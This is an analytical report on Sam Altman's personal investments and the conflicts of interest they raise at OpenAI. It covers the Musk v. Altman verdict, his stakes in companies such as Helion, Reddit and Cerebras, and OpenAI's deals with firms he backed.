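Altman's former colleagues were harsher. Toner said in video testimony that the directors had acted because of a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause". Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

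Sutskever's memo is probably the most useful of these, because he wrote it before anyone had sued and before he knew how the firing would end. He later said he regretted his part in the firing, but he still confirmed in court what he had written. The memo is good evidence of what he believed, but weaker evidence that he was right. Altman's answers are not very informative either way, because he could have given them whether he had misled the board or honestly fallen out with it.

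### A verdict about the deadline

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to bring his main claim, breach of charitable trust, and he sued on 5 August 2024. So the dispute was largely about whether the alleged breach had happened, and whether he should have known about it, before August 2021. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its business arm in 2019.

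The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "not a technical decision" but "a substantive one", and said the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Molo replied that the jurors had made no finding on breach of charitable trust. Molo is right. The jurors must have rejected Musk's account of the timing, but they stopped at the first question on the form and never reached Altman's conduct.

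The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had been honest with the old board, whether he and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, or whether Altman should be a director. Gonzalez Rogers had begun hearing evidence on remedies while the jury deliberated, but the verdict came an hour into the first witness's testimony. She never had to decide whether a former donor could have Altman removed.

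Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and she had said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this finding, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026. If Musk won, the case would most likely return to the trial court for further proceedings, and Altman would keep his seats in the meantime.

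## What Altman owns and how it became known

Musk's lawsuit produced the most detailed public list so far of Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, though it did not remove him from either of his board seats. Before the trial, outsiders had to piece together his holdings from securities filings, tax returns and newspaper investigations, which often give different values for the same stake.

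Public knowledge of Altman's investments is also a poor guide to what OpenAI's directors know. Altman could have told the board about an investment years before a newspaper reported it, or a director could have first learned of it from the newspaper.

### Hydrazine and the other funds

Altman estimated that he and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies by mid-2024, according to *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024). He and his brother Jack founded Hydrazine Capital, the best known of the firms that manage these funds, in 2012. It now operates as a family office, a private firm that manages one family's investments. *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024) estimates that in March 2024 he had $1.2 billion in Hydrazine's funds and $434 million in Apollo Projects, which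 backs "moonshots".

Some of the money in these funds belongs to other people, so the shares that Altman controls are worth more than those he owns. The University of Michigan's endowment put $105 million into Hydrazine's second fund, $75 million into its fourth and $18.7 million into Apollo Projects. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) reported these details from public filings and from documents that the university had to release under a freedom-of-information request.

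Brockman, OpenAI's president, owned another part of the family office. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reports that Brockman confirmed in court that Altman gave him a share in 2017, when it was worth $10 million. Brockman also owned shares in two companies Altman had backed, Helion and the chip maker Cerebras.

The public learned of Brockman's share in May 2026, but Musk, then an OpenAI director, had known since 2017. Altman had mentioned it to Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, and Birchall emailed Musk that Brockman might now have "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. Telling one director's employee is hardly disclosure to the board, and it is unclear whether the other directors ever heard about the arrangement.

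### Securities filings and tax returns

Publicly traded US companies must name every shareholder who owns more than 5% and disclose the holdings of their directors and top executives, however small. These disclosures are usually reliable because a company that gets them wrong can face lawsuits and penalties. However, most of Altman's investments are in private startups, which do not have to publish this information.

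Reddit was the most revealing exception. Its prospectus, filed in February 2024 when it applied to go public, showed that entities affiliated with Altman owned 8.7%, more than twice the stake of co-founder Steve Huffman. By May the figure was 7.6%, probably because Reddit had issued new shares. After Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI, its share price rose by a tenth. This added $69 million to the stake, which Jin and colleagues then valued at $754 million. The valuation used market prices, so Altman could have sold at least some of the shares at close to the market price. But Hydrazine's funds held part of the stake, so some of the gain may have belonged to outside investors.

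Oklo, which is developing nuclear fission reactors, went public in May 2024 by merging with a listed shell company that Altman had co-founded. Oklo had to disclose his shares in its filings while he was its chairman, until April 2025. Now that he has left the board, it has to name him only if he owns more than 5% of the company.

The same threshold explains why Cerebras's filings were less useful. Altman's stake was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. That would be 5% of a company worth $64 million, and Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, is worth far more. It therefore did not have to list him among its major shareholders when it went public. Its shares began trading in May 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Cerebras IPO Stock Pop; Apple-OpenAI Drama*), so his stake now has a market price.

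OpenAI's public tax returns show Altman's pay but not his portfolio. Fortune (2025) gave his salary as $76,001, higher than the $66,000 reported for 2024.

### Three newspaper investigations

The Wall Street Journal has reported much of what the filings omit. In June 2024, Jin and colleagues valued the holdings Altman controlled at $2.8 billion or more and reported that a growing number of his startups were doing business with OpenAI. They also named companies he had recently invested in that might gain customers from the AI boom. Apex Security planned to sell security software to companies that use products such as ChatGPT, and Exowatt was working on clean energy for data centres. Altman had not disclosed how much he invested in either.

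According to *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), the Journal's second investigation, in April 2026, covered Altman's approaches to Helion and Stoke Space on OpenAI's behalf. The third, in June, identified more than 80 companies in his portfolio, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them. The outlet is openly hostile, and its headline calls OpenAI Altman's private cash machine, so its figures are more useful than its commentary. If Altman's estimate of 400 companies is still roughly right, the Journal had found about a fifth of them after two years of reporting.

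Newspapers can reach private companies that securities filings miss, but they depend on sources who may know only part of the picture. This helps to explain why estimates of Altman's total wealth vary so much:

- At least $2 billion in March 2024, according to Massa and Galpotthawela, who left out companies in which his exact stake was unknown, such as Musk's brain-implant firm Neuralink.
- At least $2.8 billion in early 2024, according to the Journal, which counted what he controlled.
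- $1.9 billion in August 2025, according to Fortune.
- $4 billion in May 2026, according to Forbes.

The August 2025 figure was almost certainly too low. Four months later, his stakes in Helion and the payments company Stripe alone were worth $2.3 billion, and most of that sum was based on a Helion valuation from January 2025.

### The list shown in court

On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the jury a document listing the fair market value, on 31 December 2025, of Altman's interests in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported large stakes in Helion, Stripe and Retro Biosciences, which works on slowing ageing. Together with his stake in Cerebras, these were worth about $2.6 billion, two-thirds of it in Helion.

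The other five companies were:

- Reddit, in which Altman had sold his stake by the end of 2025.
- Lattice, a maker of staff-management software that his brother Jack co-founded.
- Humane, which made AI devices.
- Software Applications, an AI software maker.
- Formation Bio, a drug developer that uses AI.

The table sets the main figures side by side.

| Holding | Stake | Value | Date | Kind of value | Source |
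|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | About a third | $1.7 billion | 31 December 2025 | Private valuation | Reuters |
| Helion | Not public | At least $4.1 billion | June 2026 | Private valuation | 新智元, citing the Journal |
| Stripe | Not public | $633 million | 31 December 2025 | Private valuation | Reuters |
| Retro Biosciences | Not public | $258 million | 31 December 2025 | Private valuation | Reuters |
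| Cerebras | Not public | $3.2 million | 31 December 2025 | Private valuation | Reuters |
| Reddit | 7.6% | $754 million | May 2024 | Market price | Jin and colleagues |
| Reddit | None | None | End of 2025 | Sold | Reuters |
| OpenAI, through Y Combinator | Not public | Not public | May 2026 | None available | Bloomberg |

During cross-examination, Molo put Altman's stake in Helion at about a third of the company, worth around $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). This roughly matches the $1.7 billion in the document, which would be 31% of Helion at the $5.4 billion valuation investors last gave it.

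The increase to $4.1 billion came from a funding round that valued Helion at $15.5 billion. A 31% stake would be worth about $4.9 billion at that valuation, so the Journal's estimate may have been cautious, or new shares may have reduced Altman's percentage. Either way, his fortune grew by over $2 billion on paper in six months.

Private valuations like these are much less reliable than Reddit's share price. When a startup raises money, a few investors negotiate a price for new shares, and the company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. The new investors often get extra protections that make their shares worth more than older ones. Helion has no revenue, and anyone trying to sell a third of it at once might have to accept far less than a third of $15.5 billion. The same caution applies to Stripe and Retro, though Stripe has a large business that investors can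 examine.

The court document is still the best single source on these nine stakes, because it gave exact values for a single date and Altman answered questions about it under oath. It did not list everything he owned. It left out Oklo and Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup he helped found. OpenAI is backing Merge Labs and Altman sits on its board, but he holds no equity in it, according to Business Today.

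At the trial, Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. He suggested that Altman had misled the senators, because Altman has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, as Tech Brew reported. Altman's answer was accurate if "equity" means shares in his own name, but senators asking about his motives would probably have wanted to know about the indirect stake too.

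### Borrowing against the shares

None of these lists includes Altman's debts. Jin and colleagues reported that he has a line of credit from JPMorgan Chase, his longtime personal bank, and has used it to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more in private companies. They called this a rare and risky strategy for a startup investor, since so many startups fail. In 2026 the Journal added that he had pledged startup shares as collateral, which JPMorgan could claim if he did not repay. The size of the credit line and the names of the pledged companies are not public.

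Borrowing against shares lets an investor raise cash without selling them and paying tax on the gain. But it makes the shares' current valuation matter much more. Suppose an investor owns startup shares worth $1 billion, and a bank will lend up to 30% of their value. The investor borrows the full $300 million.

- If the shares fall to $600 million, the limit drops to $180 million. The investor must repay $120 million or pledge something else, which could be difficult because startup shares are hard to sell quickly.
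- If the shares rise to $2 billion, the limit rises to $600 million. The investor can borrow another $300 million without selling anything.

An investor with a loan may not be able to wait for the startups to recover from a year of paper losses, as an investor with no debt could. If the borrowed $300 million went into more startups, the investor would own $1.3 billion of shares, so a 20% fall would cost $260 million, or 26% of the original fortune.

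A contract between OpenAI and one of Altman's startups could benefit him long before he sold any shares. If the contract raised the startup's valuation, he might be able to borrow more or avoid repaying. The strength of this incentive depends on the loan. A few hundred million dollars would be easy to manage against $4 billion of assets, and a careful bank would probably value the shares well below their price in the latest funding round. But OpenAI's audit committee would need the loan's terms to judge the incentive, and a disclosure form limited to shareholdings would not provide them.

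### The OpenAI Startup Fund

A venture fund usually has a general partner, which controls the fund and chooses its investments, and limited partners, who supply most of the money. The general partner typically keeps about a fifth of the profits. OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies. Microsoft was one of the limited partners, but OpenAI invested no money of its own, and Altman legally owned the fund.

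Altman's ownership of the fund appeared in federal securities filings but attracted little attention until Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported it that February. OpenAI told Axios that it had wanted to start the fund quickly and that the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". It said the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, although by then it had lasted more than two years. Axios also asked whether any contract would have stopped Altman from keeping the fund if he had stayed fired, and got no answer.

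The filings put Altman's ownership at more than 75%. OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe said Altman had not invested his own money and would not profit from the fund's gains, according to Massa and Galpotthawela. On 29 March 2024, three weeks after the board announced its reforms, a new filing moved control of the fund to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021 (Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024)). In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI repeated that the old structure had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

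That assurance matters because the usual profit share would have been valuable. The fund had raised $175 million and held more than $325 million in gross assets by the time Altman gave up control, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. If the $150 million difference was all profit, the usual one-fifth share would be $30 million.

In May 2026 Altman testified that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the general partner position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences" (Lopatto and Field (2026)). OpenAI gave a slightly different reason in 2024, which was speed. Both could be true, since a tax problem for everyone else would make Altman the quickest choice. His denial under oath is fairly strong evidence that he did not profit,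 and nobody seems to have produced evidence of a payment.

Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, and that he had meanwhile presented himself as an "independent board member with no financial interest in the company", as quoted by Quartz. If he had no right to the profits, the fund did not give him a direct financial interest. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* adds that everyone knew he was an active investor with indirect interests in OpenAI's work, so she presumably meant direct ones.

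The complaint that he did not tell the board is harder to answer. OpenAI publicly addressed why Altman owned the fund and whether he benefited, but not whether the directors knew. Even without a profit share, he decided which startups received $175 million from OpenAI's partners under OpenAI's name. The board had good reason to want to know that, especially since it would soon find that it might need to fire him. Because the filings were public, directors could in principle have learned about his ownership from a government website before hearing about it from him.

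### What Altman told the two boards

In the summer of 2023, Altman told the technology news site The Information that his approach to conflicts of interest was to avoid investments that were directly an issue for OpenAI and to "disclose everything". Some of the directors who fired him that November believed he had not done so.

The directors must have known about some of Altman's largest holdings, because he had discussed them in public. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had put "all my liquid net worth" into the fusion company Helion ($375 million) and Retro ($180 million). Latitude Media discussed his fusion investment as a possible conflict of interest the week he was fired. The directors' complaint therefore makes more sense if it was about the hundreds of investments he had not publicised, or about which of those companies he was talking to on OpenAI's behalf.

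That December, an OpenAI spokeswoman told Mathews that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments" and followed a process for managing conflicts. The word "occasional" doesn't fit a portfolio of more than 400 companies well, although he had made many of the investments years earlier. In June 2024 Taylor said that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments".

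The two accounts, which seem to conflict, are mostly about different boards. Taylor joined after the firing, so he knew firsthand only what Altman disclosed from then on. Altman may have told the old board too little and the new one much more, especially after OpenAI adopted a stronger policy.

Taylor's statement is still weaker than it sounds, because a director cannot easily notice that an investment is missing from a list. Altman said in court that he recused himself from deals between OpenAI and companies in which he had an interest, and that the boards made the decisions. This suggests the directors knew about his stakes in those companies, but not that they had seen the rest of his portfolio. OpenAI could publish the number of holdings he has declared, which would give outsiders a rough check without exposing his finances. A number close to 400 would suggest that the board knows about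 most of his investments.

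## Deals between OpenAI and companies Altman has backed

Even if Altman has disclosed all his investments to OpenAI's directors, they still have to manage the resulting conflicts of interest. Reuters reported that he testified in May 2026 that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested. That could mean he stayed out of the deals from the start, or only that he missed the final votes.

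Announcements and filings give at least some details of five deals, apart from OpenAI's longer dealings with the fusion company Helion.

| Deal | Altman's interest | Who led it for OpenAI | Who approved it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, data and advertising, May 2024 | 7.6%, including his funds' shares | Chief operating officer | Independent directors | Not public |
| Retro Biosciences, joint research, made public January 2025 | Supplied its first $180 million | Research team | Not disclosed | Not public |
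| Software Applications, acquisition, October 2025 | Passive stake through a fund | Two executives | Two board committees | Not public |
| Cerebras, computing, January 2026 | $3.2 million at the end of 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More than $20 billion |
| Merge Labs, investment, January 2026 | Co-founder and director, reportedly without equity | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not public |

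### Reddit

OpenAI and Reddit announced their partnership on 16 May 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's governance reforms. OpenAI got live access to Reddit's posts for use in ChatGPT and other products, and agreed to advertise on Reddit. Reddit would build new features with OpenAI's models. Neither company published the price.

Altman briefly ran Reddit in 2014 (Fortune, 2024). He was its third-largest shareholder when it applied to go public, according to *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* (Robison, 2024).

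At the end of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and that the partnership was "led by OpenAI's COO [Brad Lightcap] and approved by its independent Board of Directors". Altman had rejoined the board in March, so the board was independent only if he stayed out of the decision. According to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, an OpenAI spokesperson said that he did.

Altman's testimony two years later complicates this account. Molo, Musk's lawyer, suggested that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in spearheading the negotiations. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms, and that "I had other people in the room with me". He called this a "standard corporate recusal". His answer implies that he attended at least some of the talks. Lightcap may still have led them, so OpenAI's statement could be accurate, but most readers in 2024 would have assumed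 that Altman took no part.

Having other people in the room with Altman during negotiations is a much weaker safeguard than having him stay out, because OpenAI's negotiators might hesitate to push for a lower price in front of a chief executive who owns part of the other company. The directors could correct for this by examining the terms more closely, but only if they knew he had been there.

### What the Reddit deal did for Altman's stake

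Reddit's shares closed at $56.38 on the day of the announcement, then rose 10.5% to $62.31 in after-hours trading, according to TRT World. The increase was $5.93 a share. NBC DFW put the value of Altman's stake after the rise at about $750 million, which is enough to estimate the gain:

- $750 million ÷ $62.31 = about 12 million shares
- 12 million shares × $5.93 = about $71 million

This is close to the Journal's figure of $69 million. Altman later sold the stake at prices that do not seem to be public, so it is unclear how much of the gain he kept.

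The $71 million gain does not show that OpenAI paid too much. If 12 million shares were 7.6% of Reddit, the company's total value rose by about $940 million that evening. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year under its own licence, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI’s New Deal Sees the ChatGPT Trailblazer Following a Competitor’s Lead*. At that rate, OpenAI would take more than 15 years to pay Reddit $940 million. Investors were probably hoping for other benefits too, such as similar contracts with other AI companies or more visitors from ChatGPT. Part of the rise may have been a recovery, since the shares had fallen 5.5% earlier that day.

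An overpayment would have earned Altman far less than the announcement did. Suppose OpenAI paid $90 million a year for data worth $60 million. Reddit would gain an extra $30 million a year, and a 7.6% owner's share of that would be about $2.3 million. Altman therefore had a much larger interest in whether the deal happened than in its price. Directors could catch an overpayment by comparing the price with Google's, but that comparison could not show them whether OpenAI needed the deal.

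OpenAI had good reasons to want a deal with Reddit. Google had signed one three months before OpenAI did, and OpenAI was making similar agreements with publishers, including the Financial Times.

### Retro Biosciences

Altman provided the entire $180 million in initial funding for Retro, an anti-ageing startup. Retro was vague about the source of the money when it announced the funding in mid-2022. MIT Technology Review's *Sam Altman invested $180 million into a company trying to delay death* (2023) revealed that it came from Altman.

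OpenAI and Retro built GPT-4b micro, a small AI model that OpenAI trained mostly on protein sequences. Retro's scientists used it to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell into a stem cell. The conversion normally succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of cells. With the redesigned proteins, chemical markers of a successful conversion were more than 50 times higher, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025). For one of the two proteins, more than 30% of the model's suggestions beat the natural version, compared with under 10% in a typical search.

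These are good results for a laboratory experiment, but still a long way from a treatment for ageing. OpenAI says that further tests with different donors and cell types confirmed the findings.

The work was also well timed for Retro. It revealed the collaboration in January 2025, a week before news of its plan to raise $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Altman was to provide some of the money, but the Italian financier Sandro Salsano was leading the round, according to Fortune (2025). Altman's stake was worth $258 million at the end of 2025, 43% more than the $180 million he had invested, but some or all of the increase could be money he added later.

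OpenAI's post ends with a note that Altman is an investor in Retro and that "OpenAI's research team formed the collaboration". The note does not mention any approval by directors, and it is less reassuring than it sounds because the researchers work for Altman. They may have chosen Retro because it had a suitable laboratory and a cell-reprogramming programme, because they knew the choice would please their chief executive, or for both reasons.

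A research partnership is harder to check than a purchase because it may involve no payment, so a conflict policy that applied only above a certain contract price might not cover it. OpenAI contributed staff time, computing power and a custom model that it says is "not broadly available", so Retro's competitors could not buy the same help. In return, OpenAI got a demonstration of its technology, and it published the research for others to use. To judge whether the exchange was fair, outsiders would need to know who owns the new proteins and whether OpenAI considered working with other biotech companies.

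### Software Applications

OpenAI made its most complete disclosure about a little-known deal, its October 2025 purchase of Software Applications, the maker of Sky, an AI assistant for Mac computers. OpenAI (2025) said that a fund associated with Altman held a "passive investment" in Software Applications, that executives Nick Turley and Fidji Simo had led the acquisition, and that the board's "independent Transaction and Audit Committees" had approved it.

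The disclosure is the clearest public evidence that the audit committee approves individual deals. In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI had said only that the committee oversaw the administration of the conflict policy. The disclosure also shows that the board had a transaction committee, which OpenAI did not mention when it announced the 2024 reforms.

The main detail missing from OpenAI's announcement is the price. In an acquisition, the buyer pays the target's shareholders directly, so they receive all of any overpayment, rather than only a rise in the value of their shares. If the fund owned 2% of Software Applications, it would receive $200,000 of every extra $10 million OpenAI paid. The announcement also does not specify whether OpenAI paid in cash. If it paid in its own shares, a fund associated with Altman may have become a shareholder in OpenAI.

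### Cerebras

Cerebras makes unusually large chips that run AI models quickly. According to Cerebras (2026), the company and OpenAI had held frequent technical meetings since 2017. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing in stages through 2028. In the announcement, it did not mention that Altman and Brockman had invested in Cerebras, or say who had negotiated and approved the deal. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised OpenAI, according to the firm's *S&C Advises OpenAI on Partnership with Cerebras* (2026).

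Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Cerebras. Anonymous sources had valued the deal at more than $10 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity* (2026). In its May 2026 share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) put the figure at more than $20 billion, about 40 times its revenue for 2025. The prospectus also contains three terms that OpenAI had left out of its announcement:

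- OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in cash, computing or hardware.
- Cerebras cannot sell certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors.
- OpenAI received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 33.4 million shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 for all of them.

At the $185 offering price, those shares would be worth about $6.2 billion. OpenAI earned the first 4.5 million of them, worth $825 million at that price, by making the loan. It earns most of the rest as Cerebras delivers computing capacity, and gets all the shares only if it raises its order from 750 megawatts to 2,000. Weinberg's *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* estimated that OpenAI's windfall could eventually exceed $5 billion.

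Altman's gain was much smaller. Cerebras sold shares to investors at $36.23 in September 2025, $89.02 in January 2026 and $185 in May. If the court document used the $36.23 price, Altman's $3.2 million stake was about 88,000 shares, which would have been worth about $16 million at the May price. 新智元, citing the Journal, reported that the stake had grown more than sixfold by June, which would make it worth at least $19 million, or about 0.5% of his estimated $4 billion fortune.

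OpenAI's order was probably a major reason for the rise, so Altman benefited from it. But he seems unlikely to have steered a $20 billion purchase for a gain of that size, and OpenAI's own profit on the warrant could be hundreds of times larger. OpenAI may have left his stake out of the announcement because it considered the stake too small to matter. A sensible conflict policy could well allow that omission, although a one-line disclosure would have been easy to add.

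However, the warrant does not show that the deal was good for OpenAI, because it is partly a discount, and a supplier can offer a generous discount on an inflated price. Cerebras, the seller, wrote that it believed the terms of its deals with insiders and major shareholders, among which it listed the OpenAI agreement, were comparable to those between unrelated parties. Its audit committee had not reviewed the agreement under its policy on such deals, which took effect only after the share offering.

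### Merge Labs

The day after the Cerebras announcement, OpenAI said it was investing in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup. OpenAI also agreed to work with Merge on AI models for its research. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman among the co-founders "in a personal capacity". It does not give the size of the investment or identify who negotiated or approved it.

Merge raised $252 million in all, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. OpenAI described itself as "participating" in the round, but Merge said that OpenAI led it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*. This matters because the lead investor usually negotiates the price that the others accept. The private equity firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, also invested.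 Their investment is some evidence that the price was reasonable, but it is weaker evidence if they were following OpenAI, since they may have been paying for a connection to OpenAI as much as for Merge's technology.

Altman reportedly owns no shares in Merge, so a high valuation would not directly enrich him. But he sits on its board and therefore owes a duty of loyalty to both Merge and OpenAI. Merge would want a higher price for its shares than OpenAI would want to pay. Describing his role at Merge as personal makes clear that he does not represent OpenAI there, which is why the two duties can conflict.

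At other companies, Altman has dealt with this problem by leaving the board. He gave up the chair of the nuclear company Oklo in April 2025, and left Helion's board in March 2026 while it was exploring a larger deal with OpenAI. Resigning ends his duty to the other company but does not affect any shares he owns in it. Those shares are the bigger problem at Helion, where he owns a large stake. At Merge, the bigger problem is his board seat, which he could give up without losing money if he really has no equity.

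### Brockman's shares and what they do to a recusal

A recusal fails if the person who takes over the decision stands to gain in the same way.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, shares some of Altman's financial interests through stakes in Cerebras, Helion and Altman's family office. He disclosed in court on 4 May 2026 that he had owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Asked whether he was loyal to Altman, he said, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

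Brockman's share in Altman's family office is more troublesome than the shares in Cerebras or Helion because it could give him an interest in many of Altman's investments, including some he has never heard of. A company lawyer who checked only Brockman's personal shareholdings would not find them. If Altman properly recused himself from talks with a startup that the family office owned, and Brockman took over, OpenAI's negotiator would still stand to gain from the startup's success.

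Brockman also has a strong reason to protect OpenAI's money. His stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation, so he would gain from OpenAI overpaying a supplier only if he owned more than about 3.5% of that supplier. This makes deliberate favouritism towards Cerebras seem unlikely, at least recently. But he had no stake in OpenAI to lose during any talks about buying Cerebras that took place before 2019, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit.

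There is no public evidence that Brockman negotiated any of the five deals, and he has had no vote on the board since 2023. His interests matter because he is the sort of senior executive who would naturally stand in for Altman. The problem is milder for the executives OpenAI did name, Lightcap, Turley and Simo. All three worked under Altman, so he could influence their careers even if none of them owned a share in the other company.

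Independent directors can address this, but they rely on information that staff prepare. For a large deal, the audit committee could ask everyone on the negotiating team to declare any interest they share with Altman, including investments through his funds. OpenAI has not said whether the committee does this.

### Judging the deals from outside

OpenAI has no consistent practice for disclosing these deals. The fullest disclosure came in October 2025, but OpenAI's announcements of the Cerebras and Merge deals three months later did not mention approval by directors. Independent directors may well have approved both. OpenAI also makes its disclosures in announcements, so talks that have not led to one can stay hidden until a journalist finds out about them, as happened with Altman's approach to the rocket maker Stoke Space in 2025.

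Outsiders can confirm share prices and much of the Cerebras agreement, because securities law penalises false statements in a prospectus. They have to take OpenAI's or Altman's word for the recusals and committee approvals. The Reddit case is a reason not to rely too heavily on short statements about who led a deal.

The Journal's count of at least ten Altman-backed companies with OpenAI deals, signed or under negotiation, is not very informative either. OpenAI buys from and sells to many technology companies, and Altman has invested in hundreds, so one would expect some overlap even if he never intervened. A better test would be whether his companies got deals more often, or on better terms, than similar companies he had not backed.

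The most useful evidence would differ from deal to deal:

- For Reddit, the price and the advertising commitment, set against Google's licence.
- For Retro, a list of other biotech companies that OpenAI considered.
- For Cerebras, rival bids, and the cost of running the same model on other suppliers' chips after subtracting the value of the warrant.
- For Merge, the price per share and the name of the investor who negotiated it.

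For all of these deals, it would help to know how often the audit committee had rejected a deal with one of Altman's companies or demanded better terms. A committee that has approved every proposal may have seen only good ones, but a few refusals would be much stronger evidence that it scrutinizes proposals before approving them.

If OpenAI sells shares to the public, some details of these deals should become public. Cerebras's prospectus describes every deal since January 2023 worth more than $120,000 in which a director, senior executive or major shareholder had a significant interest, and OpenAI's would need a similar section. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments.

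Total related-party spending would not be enough to show how much OpenAI spends with Altman's startups. About 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, according to 新智元's account of the confidential filing, but much of that paid investors such as Microsoft for computing. A deal with one of Altman's startups could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and barely change the figure.

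## Helion: one conflict followed from start to finish

Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, wants to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. It is Altman's largest known investment, and OpenAI has considered buying its power and its shares. Court testimony and press reports cover most of these dealings, including an investment that OpenAI turned down, so Helion is the best example of how recusal works in practice at OpenAI.

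### A power company with no power to sell

No company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power, according to GeekWire. Helion (2026) announced that its prototype, Polaris, had heated its fuel to more than 150 million degrees Celsius. The company is building its first power plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington, and agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts from 2028.

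Helion has also softened several of its targets. Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company once expected Polaris to generate more electricity than it consumed as soon as 2024. Helion now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which Polaris could do by converting a little fusion energy into electricity, even if it consumed far more than it generated. A Helion executive has acknowledged that Orion won't reach full power before 2029 or 2030.

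Some physicists doubt the design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replied that it recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and does so before the ions cool.

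Altman has owned shares in Helion since 2014, according to Business Today. He recruited the company into Y Combinator and became its chairman in 2015. In 2021 he put $375 million into a $500 million funding round, a quarter of everything Helion had raised by June 2026. He confirmed in court that he owned about a third of the company.

### The power agreements

OpenAI's board discussed a large energy deal with Helion before it fired Altman. According to Local News Matters (2026), Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their financial interests in Helion to the board and did not vote. She still found the proposal "super out of left field" compared with the other deals the board had considered, and called it a "major bet on a speculative technology". She also testified that the deal had made her deeply uneasy and that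 she had voiced her concerns, according to AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*.

Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk and was a party to his lawsuit before she dropped her claims. OpenAI's lawyer confronted her with differences between her testimony and her earlier deposition. But the disclosure and the abstentions help OpenAI, and she had no obvious reason to invent them, so those parts of her account are probably true. She also accepted that electricity would be the main bottleneck in building more powerful models (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*).

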